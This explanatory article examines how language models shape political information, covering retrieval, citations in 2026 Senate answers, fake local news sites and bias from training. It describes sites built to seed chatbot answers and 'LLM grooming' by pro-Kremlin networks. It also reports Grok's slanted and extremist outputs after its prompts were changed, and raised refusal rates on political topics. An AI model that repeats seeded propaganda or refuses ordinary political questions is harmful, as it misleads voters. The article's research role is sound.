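# How language models affect democratic debate: summaries, recommendations and minority viewpoints

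## Where do language models stand between citizens and political information?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they write the short answers that Google and Bing now place above search results. People use these products to find out what a candidate thinks about rents, whether a claim from a debate is true, or what a new bill would do, so the software chooses and words part of what they learn about politics.

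Citizens have always needed others to provide them with political information. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, quotes Walter Lippmann's 1922 remark that the world people must deal with politically is "out of reach, out of sight, out of mind". Newspapers and broadcasters provided this information first, and search engines and social media joined them later. Language models are the newest source, and their role is somewhat different.

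The influence of language models could show up in what they write, what people see, what people come to think, or public debate as a whole. Evidence about one of these isn't enough to draw conclusions about the others. A model can write a one-sided answer that few people read, and those who do read it may not change their minds.

### Four roles

When a city council proposes closing a shopping street to cars, a resident can ask a chatbot whether the closure is a good idea. The model determines which arguments appear in the answer, in what order and with how much confidence. The resident sees only the finished text and can't tell from it whether an argument has been left out.

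The resident can instead ask for a summary of the local paper's report, which anybody can compare with the original. The summary can change the framing, meaning the choice of words, emphasis and context that shapes how a reader understands the same facts. For example, it might use "ban" where the report used "trial", or move the shopkeepers' losses from the first sentence to the last.

The council may ask a model to summarize 2,000 written public comments in one page. If thirty residents share a worry about wheelchair access that nobody else raised, the summary may or may not include it. Their worry is a minority viewpoint, which is an opinion or line of reasoning that few people in the group hold, whether or not those people belong to a demographic minority.

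A news app or social network can also use a language model to score articles and posts and decide which the resident sees first. The model leaves the text unchanged and affects only whether anyone reads it.

Real products combine these roles. An AI search answer is text that a model writes and a search engine shows above or in place of the usual links. Producing it involves ranking pages, summarising several of them and answering a question. The primer *LLM Civic Discourse* adds writing assistants to the list of places where models now handle political text.

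An editor decides which events become news, a practice that media scholars call gatekeeping. A search engine decides which pages come first, but it traditionally left the wording of each page to its author, and a reader who disliked the top result could see the next one underneath. A language model selects and rewrites in the same step. Editors rewrite too, but a newspaper prints one text for all its readers, and a politician who feels misquoted can point to the page. Metaxa and Engler (2026) explain in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that model outputs, by contrast, vary by chance, differ between users as products store more about each of them, and often vanish when the user closes the page. They estimate that a researcher has to repeat the same prompt fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result.

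A model's answer about the street closure depends partly on retrieval, the step in which it searches the web or an archive before answering. Software turns the resident's question into one or more search queries, fetches some pages, and adds passages from them to the text that the model works from. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, which ended well before last night's council meeting. Retrieval can make the answer current, but the answer will probably leave out any argument that appears only on pages the search missed.

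Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human or automatic raters prefer, also affects how models answer political questions. After only its first round of training, a model can continue a political question in many ways, including with a rant. The developer has the model produce several answers to the same question, and raters pick the one they prefer. In a common version, a second model learns from these choices to predict which answer a rater would pick, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score higher with the second model. The raters' preferences for tone, caution and balance can therefore spread to subjects they never rated. Metaxa and Engler point to research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints after the initial training led models to summarise several positions where they might have taken one. Preference training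 is also one suspected cause of slant, a consistent tilt towards one political side.

### Why it matters whether people meet opposing views

Theorists of democracy have several reasons for wanting people to encounter views they don't hold. The simplest is that voters can't choose an option they have never heard of. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who have never heard the best case against their own opinion hardly know the case for it. Deliberative democrats, who think a decision's legitimacy depends on the public reasoning that precedes it, hold that the losing side has good reason to accept a result only if its arguments were heard. On this view, hearing minority viewpoints is especially important because they usually lose the vote.

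Citizens can take part in democratic debate without studying every issue. Shin cites Lupia and McCubbins, who argue that people can judge reasonably well by using trusted sources as shortcuts, and Page and Shapiro, who argue that aggregate public opinion can stay stable and coherent while individuals waver. Exposure to opposing views may also have a drawback, since Diana Mutz found in *Hearing the Other Side* (2006) that Americans who talk politics with opponents are more tolerant but take less part in politics. Still, if many citizens use a language model as a shortcut, what it leaves out matters a good deal.

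The fear that technology would cut people off from opposing views is older than chatbots. In *Republic.com* (2001), Cass Sunstein warned of echo chambers, in which people choose like-minded company and hear their own opinions repeated. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser put more of the blame on ranking algorithms. He argued that they use each person's clicks to show them more of the same and leave out the rest without their knowledge.

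Studies have found little support for the strong form of this worry. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, working at Facebook, studied 10.1 million American users in 2015 and concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to the other side's news more than the ranking algorithm did. A year later, Flaxman, Goel and Rao published a study of the browsing records of 50,000 American news readers. Social media and search were associated with greater ideological distance between readers, but also with more exposure to the side each reader liked less. In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for one group. They found no measurable effect on affective polarization (dislike of people on the other political side) or on the other attitudes they had set out to measure.

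So social media algorithms do not appear to polarise people by sealing them off, at least over a few months. This is only limited reassurance about language models, because the researchers studied systems that reorder or link to other people's writing, not systems that rewrite it.

### Two kinds of diversity, and a way to count

Distinguishing individual exposure diversity from collective diversity resolves the apparent contradiction in Flaxman and colleagues' result. Individual exposure diversity is the variety of sources or viewpoints that one person sees, while collective diversity is the variety across a whole population.

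A chatbot can increase individual diversity, the range of views each person reads, while reducing collective diversity, the range read across a population. In a hypothetical town, four newspapers each take a different view of a street closure, and each is read by a quarter of the residents. Each resident reads one view, and the town as a whole reads four. If everyone then replaces the papers with the same chatbot, which gives a fair account of the two most common views, each resident reads two views, but so does the town as a whole. No resident could tell from their own screen that the town's range had shrunk. Conversely, a chatbot that tailored its answers to each user could narrow what each person reads while increasing the variety across the town.

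Counting viewpoints like this ignores how much room each one gets. A standard remedy is the effective number of viewpoints, exp(H), where

H = −Σ p ln p

and p is the share that each viewpoint has of the text, or of the attention. H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and taking the exponential turns it back into a count. Three viewpoints with equal shares give exactly 3, and a single viewpoint gives 1.

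Suppose a chatbot's answer on the street closure devotes 70 per cent of its sentences to the supporters' case, 20 per cent to the shopkeepers' objections and 10 per cent to wheelchair access. Then H = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802, and exp(H) is about 2.2. If the shares are 90, 10 and 0, the empty category adds nothing, so H = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and exp(H) is about 1.4. A researcher can apply the formula to one person's reading to measure individual diversity, or to the pooled reading of a population to measure collective diversity.

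The measure barely changes when a summary omits a very small minority opinion. Shares of 50, 49 and 1 per cent give 2.1 effective viewpoints, and removing the smallest lowers the figure only to 2.0. Coverage, the share of distinct opinions in the source material that a summary expresses, falls by contrast from 100 to 67 per cent. The results also depend heavily on how the researcher groups opinions. Grouping the shopkeepers and the wheelchair users together as "opponents" lowers the score of the earlier answer from 2.2 to 1.8.

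### How many people use AI for news and politics

The widest survey is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which draws on almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, but only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 and 5 per cent in the oldest group. It is also higher at both political extremes, at 16 per cent on the far left and 15 per cent on the far right, which the institute links to the greater interest in news these groups tend to have.

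Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. Experience may reassure people, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them; a one-off survey can't distinguish between these explanations. When users were asked what they do with chatbots for news, 42 per cent mentioned asking follow-up questions, 34 per cent getting summaries, and 33 per cent asking whether a news source is reliable, so some also use chatbots to assess other intermediaries.

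American polls differ widely on how many people use, or expect to use, AI for news and political information. Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 per cent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally and 39 per cent had used it to understand politics at least rarely. They also cite a February poll in which 39 per cent of voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare* gives a much lower headline figure of 7 per cent. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 per cent of adults were doing so in October.

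A large part of the gap comes from which answers the pollster counts. In Gallup's May survey, 2 per cent of respondents relied on AI for news "a great deal" and 5 per cent "a fair amount", which together make the 7 per cent. Another 12 per cent answered "some" and 23 per cent "only a little", so 42 per cent relied on AI at all. The cut-off has much the same effect in Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) and in the Pew Research Center survey described in Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026).

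| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Stricter cut-off | Any use at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Reliance on AI tools for news | 7% (at least a fair amount) | 42% |
| Verasight, June | How often people get news from chatbots | 19% (at least sometimes) | 39% |
| Haner, August | How often people get news from chatbots | 15% (at least sometimes) | 35% |

Polls suggest that between a third and a half of American adults have at least some contact with AI as a news source. Far fewer use it regularly for news.

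Estimates of use also depend on what the survey asks about. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of adults said that they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44 per cent chose reasons for use from a list, which may have reminded them of one-off uses. Shin reports that in October 2025 about two in ten Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, but only a third of those had used chatbots to look for it. That third is roughly 7 per cent of adults, close to Van Green's 8 per cent a year later. This small group wanted fairly consequential help. According to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 per cent sought candidates' positions and 40 per cent sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

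Forecasts of one's own behaviour are even less reliable. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May poll of registered voters, found that 15 per cent expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. A very similar question in February had produced a figure of 39 per cent. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but differences in the samples or the preceding questions might. The lower forecast was more accurate, judging by October's 8 per cent.

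Most of these questions also miss people who encounter AI text without going to a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that in August 2026, 77 per cent of American adults came across AI summaries in search at least sometimes. Fifty-nine per cent saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 per cent in 2025, though some of that rise may only mean that people have started to notice them. Many people use search for political information. Caucus AI found that 62 per cent of registered voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 37 per cent of adults said they turn first to an internet search to check midterm news, while 4 per cent said they turn to a chatbot.

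Nobody has a good figure for how many of those political searches bring up an AI answer, and Google withholds its AI Overviews from some queries about breaking news. Lieb (2025) found, in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, that people are less likely to click through to other websites when a summary appears. So the first AI-written text many voters read about a candidate is probably a search summary they didn't ask for.

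## How does a chatbot choose the sources behind a political answer?

A search summary or chatbot reply about a Senate candidate is usually based on a few web pages that the software found seconds earlier. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call this process the "voter information funnel". The model draws on what it learned in training, writes web searches, receives a list of pages, reads some of them and cites a few. A viewpoint can be lost at any of these steps.

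### From question to citation

A hypothetical independent candidate enters a Senate race in August and campaigns mainly on water rights. In October, a voter asks a chatbot about the race.

The model starts with what it learned in training, which probably predates the independent's campaign but includes how Senate elections work and who the incumbent is. If the model then searches the web, this knowledge affects what it looks up. Some answers cite no sources at all. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which compares AI search products on the English and Chinese web, reports that the share of queries that produced citations ranged from 80.8 per cent on Google's AI to 100 per cent on Grok and Perplexity.

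Next the model writes its search queries, which Miyazaki and Thompson call its first editorial decision. A search for polls mostly returns pages about the front-runners, and a search for the positions of two named candidates will probably miss a third candidate. In their study, Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for candidates' positions in 6 per cent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. Grok looked up candidates, issues and how to vote.

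The voter's wording also affects which sources a chatbot cites. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. When questions repeated common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18 to 4 per cent of citations, while local news rose to 31 per cent and partisan outlets also gained share. The language of the question has an effect too. Only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so a voter who can't read English could not check most of them.

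A search engine or index then returns a list of pages. The independent's website may be missing because no crawler has visited it, or it may rank too low to make the list. File formats can also matter. For *AI blind spots in NH politics*, Business NH Magazine asked chatbots about New Hampshire legislation and never saw a link to the legislature's own website. The chatbots linked to commercial bill trackers instead. In one case, ChatGPT and Perplexity both presented a licence as compulsory based on a 2022 bill that legislators had sent for further study. The magazine suspects that the official site's old technology and many PDFs explain the missing links.

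The model then reads some of the listed pages, or passages from them. If a long article mentions the independent only once, in its second-to-last paragraph, the model may never read that passage. But an answer can also be more useful than a list of links, because the model can comment on the quality of what it reads. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked how many people had signed a Taiwanese petition for the president's resignation. ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

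Finally, the model attaches citations, which don't reliably show what went into the answer. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT was the worst of the four chatbots at crediting the news outlets it drew on. A researcher who counts citations can therefore miss pages that shaped the text, and can't tell whether an uncited page was never found or was read and discarded.

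### What the models read about the 2026 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson studied the funnel during a real election. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, they asked five models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day. They deliberately left the question open-ended so that each model had to choose whether to give voting instructions, the candidates' positions or the state of the race.

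GPT and Claude cited very different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations were news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site.

Neither mix of sources is clearly better for minority viewpoints. A campaign site gives a candidate's full case and leaves out the critics. A news report may quote the critics, but reporters often devote their space to who is ahead. An independent candidate with a website but no press coverage would have a better chance with GPT, if GPT searched for more than the two main parties. A group that opposes both candidates would probably do better with Claude if a local reporter had quoted it.

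The models also favoured different newsrooms.

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Mostly candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | AP |
| Claude | Often polls, seldom positions | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Mostly candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | The New York Times |

AP has licensed part of its archive to OpenAI since 2023, which may help explain GPT's preference for it, though AP also covers nearly every race and its reports are free to read. Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, so an article cited from Yahoo could come from almost any newsroom. Some models cited Kalshi, a market for betting on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

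Most pairs of models shared less than 10 per cent of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. This low overlap helps collective diversity, up to a point. Suppose each of the five models cites ten pages about a race and no two models share more than one page. A town that uses only one model gets answers based on ten pages, while a town split evenly among the five gets answers based on at least 40. Low overlap also limits the damage one bad page can do, since a false story that gets into one model's answer may not get into the others.

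An individual voter gains from this only if they consult more than one chatbot. The town gains less if most people choose the same product. If people use the five models equally, the effective number of models, exp(H), is 5. If 80 per cent use one model and 5 per cent use each of the others, it drops to about 2.2.

Answers from a single model vary by chance, so the overlap in sources between two models is most informative when compared with the overlap between two answers from the same model. If two GPT answers to the same question shared only 20 per cent of their sources, a 10 per cent overlap between GPT and Claude would be much less striking. Different sources also don't necessarily offer different viewpoints. Five newspapers can print the same AP report, and a state election office and a local broadcaster may list the same two candidates and omit the same third.

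### Is AI search more concentrated than ordinary search?

Different products can cite largely different sources even when each relies heavily on a few. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, found that the engines cited a few web domains repeatedly and many others only once or twice. Government websites received 33 per cent of the citations to the 25 most cited domains, and very few of those 25 were news outlets.

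*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reports the same general pattern, though the most-cited sites differed by platform. Reddit ranked first on Google's AI. Chinese products rarely cited the English-language sites in the comparison, apart from technical ones such as GitHub. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, appeared only in answers from Baidu's own chatbot, Wenxin.

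*Synthetic Sources?* found news to be scarce, but in data from Gardner's organisation, local and regional news outlets account for 17 per cent of citations and national ones for 10.8 per cent. The questions differed, since Gardner's were all about elections, and the way of counting probably matters too. If hundreds of local papers each receive a few citations, none will appear among the 25 most cited domains, even if together they supply more links than the national press. A ranking of domains can therefore make AI search look worse for local journalism than it is.

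Campaign sites' share of citations also depends on the sample. They make up 4.6 per cent of Gardner's citations, which cover seven products and many kinds of question, but almost a fifth of GPT's in the Senate study. Their share relative to social media also changed over time. Over Gardner's whole period, social media had the larger share, at 6 per cent. In October, however, the products cited social media much less, especially Instagram, and cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. Someone who posts only on Instagram would have become much harder to find within a few weeks, even if what they wrote hadn't changed.

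A few popular outlets already dominated the news results of traditional search engines before language models arrived. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits that consistently found this pattern, regardless of the user or personalisation settings. Low-credibility sites rarely appeared, and some audits found that Google tended to show more left-leaning sources. So AI search's reliance on a few domains is not in itself evidence of a change. Researchers would have to run the same questions through both kinds of search to show one.

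In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made a narrow comparison of AI answers and search engines, testing how often each led to state-controlled or state-aligned media. The AI answers mostly cited such outlets at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. The number of sources may not have changed much either. Gardner's totals work out at about ten citations per answer, the same as the ten links on a traditional results page. But a results page shows a headline and a line or two of each source's own text, whereas a model can build nine tenths of an answer from one page and cite the other nine for details.

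### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the midterms, NewsGuard ran a different audit, on partisan websites that pose as independent local papers, which journalists call "pink slime". Two of its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them at length. The analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, wrote questions about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered, and posed those questions to seven chatbots.

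The chatbot cited at least one of these sites in 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers. In 7.7 per cent, they were the only sources cited in the text of the answer, although the list at the end included others. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a source was partisan.

ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8 per cent, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2 per cent. Copilot and Perplexity were both at 54.2 per cent, Claude at 50, Gemini at 41.7 and Meta AI at 37.5. The 168 answers from seven chatbots work out to 24 each, so ChatGPT's rate represents 17 answers and Grok's seven. That is a real gap, but the order of the chatbots in between could easily change if the test were repeated.

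The analysts chose topics that the partisan sites had written about. That is a sensible way to test whether chatbots filter out such sites, but the resulting 48.2 per cent doesn't show how often voters meet them when asking ordinary political questions. In Gardner's broader sample, which offers a rough check, partisan outlets of all kinds made up only 8.3 per cent of citations, even on the attack questions. But if those answers contained the usual ten or so links, that is nearly one partisan link per answer. The two results are therefore closer than they look, because the 48.2 per cent is a share of answers and the 8.3 per cent is a share of links.

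The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. The analysts suggest that this gap may reflect volume more than political bias, because the left-leaning sites posted far more often. If they are right, a political camp can get cited more often in chatbot answers by publishing more.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard sells a browser extension, at $4.95 a month, that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, though anyone with the same questions could easily check the basic counts. Novaknown also gives an example of how little a reader can learn from a citation. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation,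 a Republican-aligned group. It took reporting by the Juneau Independent, a real local paper unconnected to either, to tell readers who owned them.

### Publishers that shut out AI crawlers

Before a search tool can return a page, a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) normally has to visit it. A publisher can use a file named robots.txt to state which parts of a site each crawler may visit. Crawlers can ignore this file, so some publishers also set their servers to refuse AI crawlers outright. NPR's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) describes a third option from the cloud company Cloudflare, which requires AI companies to pay a site before their crawlers scan it. Publishers want this payment partly because they lose visits when readers stop at the AI summary.

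A newspaper can block some AI crawlers and allow others. OpenAI, for example, runs one crawler to collect training text and another to index pages for search, so a newspaper can keep its archive out of training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. If it blocks both, its articles no longer appear in the list of pages the model receives.

Campaigns and partisan publishers have the opposite incentive. They want as many people as possible to see their text, and most of them don't depend on subscriptions or advertising. Suppose a search about a local race would return eight newspaper articles and two pages from partisan sites. If six of the newspapers block the crawler, four pages remain, and the partisan share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, even though nobody has changed how pages are ranked. The results also lose anyone quoted only in those six papers. Commentators on Miyazaki and Thompson's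 earlier paper about Japanese politics had a related worry that AI might end up rewarding partisan content.

The logic is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown, because a count of citations can't separate blocked pages from ignored ones. Some older evidence suggests that access agreements matter. A reporter at the journalism institute Poynter (2024) ran election searches in ChatGPT on 1 November 2024 and found that only 32 of the first 100 links came from newsrooms that had no deal with OpenAI. When one search touched on the South Florida Sun Sentinel, which was suing OpenAI, the reply gave the lawsuit as the reason it could not quote the paper. This was one person's test on one day, and the products have changed since. The Senate study suggests that a dispute with one AI company doesn't keep a paper out of every chatbot. The New York Times was the outlet Grok used most, although the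 paper is also suing OpenAI and charges for most of its articles.

### Writing for the machines

Some publishers write pages specifically for models to find. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR on a group of 37 such sites. Less than two weeks before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

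Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how the sites worked. They explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers. Many articles were written as questions and answers, which a model can match to a voter's question and quote almost word for word. Every site had an llms.txt file, a plain-text list of its articles that few ordinary websites offer. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement.

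NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network's sites in 19 answers. Gemini never cited them, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites did not appear in Google's first page of results or its AI Overviews either. Asking each question only once is a weakness of the test, but when NPR later repeated one query five times, the Beacon appeared every time.

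The operator set up all 37 sites on 15 September, and ChatGPT was citing them five weeks later. That is almost certainly too soon for the text to have been included in a new round of training, so the chatbot must have found it by live search. In early October at least one of the sites ranked above Ballotpedia on Google's first page, and Google said it took "swift action" after detecting a policy violation. Either this enforcement or a general skill at recognising fake newspapers may explain Google's clean record.

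There has been a longer argument over whether such seeding works for Russian propaganda. A 2024 NewsGuard audit, summarised in Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024), found that ten chatbots repeated narratives from a network of fake local news sites 32 per cent of the time. The sites were the work of an American based in Moscow. Attention has since moved to the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and attract few human readers. Some researchers concluded that the network was aimed at language models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". *Russia's AI manipulation playbook* describes one technique, in which a story from a state outlet such as Tass, which the EU has banned, is republished on sites that seem unconnected to it. A model that avoids Tass may still pick up the story from those sites.

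NewsGuard's yearly comparison (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. TIME's *Chatbots parroting Russian propaganda* connects the rise with the arrival of web search in chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes. People who think that seeding works by design can cite these findings, but they show only that chatbots use bad pages, not that the tactics of the people who wrote those pages are the reason.

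The rival explanation is that chatbots cite such pages when they can find little else. A topic with few credible pages is called a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed study, found little evidence of grooming and concluded that references to Kremlin-linked sites can reflect gaps in credible information. NPR reports a similar result from Morgan Wack at the University of Zurich, whose working paper found that AI tools were wrong more often where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

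The experiment that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026 also counts against the more alarming accounts. They took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the claim about three quarters of the time. They left it entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of every narrative in the test, so the chatbots had at least some corrective material to draw on. Source quality may still matter, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

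Design and a scarcity of other sources can work together, as they probably did for the American sites. These sites were built for chatbots and did best where they had the least competition. One covered five Michigan city council candidates, and ChatGPT cited it for all five. Few other pages are likely to discuss a council candidate's policies in detail. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the House races, because they were competitive, reporters covered them, and Google returned other pages about them.

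An AI company can remove a network of fake newspapers once somebody spots it, but this doesn't fill the data void. Filling it takes reliable pages that the model can reach. If the only paper covering a council race blocks AI crawlers, a chatbot still faces a void even though the reporting exists.

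## Why do a model's own answers favour some opinions over others?

A chatbot's answer depends only partly on the pages it finds. Using the same ten articles about closing a shopping street to cars, it could argue for the closure, argue against it or list considerations. The answer a resident gets also depends on the text the model learned from, the answers raters liked, the developer's standing instructions and how the resident asks.

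### The text a model learns from

A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it more readily produces opinions that appear often in its training text. Most companies keep that text secret, so in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied three models whose training text is public: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents from the training text and used other language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

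About 95 per cent of the documents in the first and largest round of training took no side. Among the rest, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratios were higher in the smaller datasets that Olmo 3's developers used in later training, at 4.5 and 6.3 to one.

The team then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting advice websites and compared the answers with the documents' positions on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, which is a rough estimate because it rests on only eight issues. It also can't show that different text would have produced different answers. It is more informative that Olmo 3 leaned the same way before preference training as after it, because this means raters can't be the only cause.

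Training text may also favour established parties over others. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier tests in which Lerner and Yvon had models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left and far right. They also translated the Greens' speeches poorly, which doesn't fit a simple left-right pattern.

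### How a 60/40 split becomes 100/0

Suppose a model has learned from local writing that 60 per cent of residents support the street closure and 40 per cent oppose it, and 1,000 people ask it for a one-word verdict. If the model picks answers in proportion to what it has learned, about 600 people read "yes" and 400 read "no". If it always gives the most likely answer, all 1,000 read "yes", and the view held by 40 per cent of residents disappears. The effective number of viewpoints across the answers falls from 1.96 to 1.

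Preference training pushes models in this direction. Say that 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer in favour of the closure. The developer adjusts the model towards the raters' choices but penalises it for drifting from its earlier version. In theory, the adjustment ends with

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the old odds were even and β is 1, the model gives the favoured answer 60 per cent of the time. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that in practice the method raises the raters' split to the 10th or 100th power. At the 10th power, 60/40 becomes 98/2. At the 100th, the minority answer all but vanishes.

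How often the earlier model gave each answer also matters. If it gave the supporters' answer 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the opponents' answer, then with β at 1 the trained model still gives the supporters' answer 86 per cent of the time. An answer that the earlier model never gave stays at zero whatever the raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case preference collapse and reports finding it in experiments with two small models.

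Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. In the experiments behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), nearly all of one model's candidate answers reflected values of individual self-expression, so the raters' recorded preferences tilted that way too. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of preference training, puts the number of raters at only around a thousand, mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

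Tests of finished models show how far the narrowing can go. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose evenly among several options, but more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same one. As the title suggests, the models could still describe the even distribution they failed to produce. Similarly, in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), later training made models better at estimating how a population's views are distributed, but made the opinions they wrote less varied. A resident who asks "What do people think about the closure?" therefore probably has a better chance of seeing the minority view than one who asks "Is the closure a good idea?"

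Narrowing doesn't have to favour one side. If most raters like answers that set out both cases, the same formula will produce a model that does so nearly every time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a comparison of 13 models, found that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. The danger is greatest when the training signal is one-sided. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that more training on such a signal made the favoured view dominate by default and made it harder for users to steer the model towards any other.

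### Instructions from the developer

A developer can quickly change a finished model's answers by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

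In July, xAI instructed Grok, in a published prompt, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted that instruction and later blamed the behaviour on instructions in outdated code, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

A model's general tilt seems harder to change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes a test of seven chatbots in which only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. In a Washington Post test that Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes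 that Grok took only a right-leaning position on trans rights, matching Musk's, and infers that someone had intervened on that topic. That inference is plausible but unproven. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built on "Christian values and conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

Developers can also make a model decline to answer. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of prompts on topics politically sensitive in China. Their own weekly monitoring suggests that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to its usual rate a week later. They can't tell whether OpenAI changed something or the timing was a coincidence. A test run only during the debate would have overstated how often GPT-5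 usually refuses such questions.

### Agreement with the user

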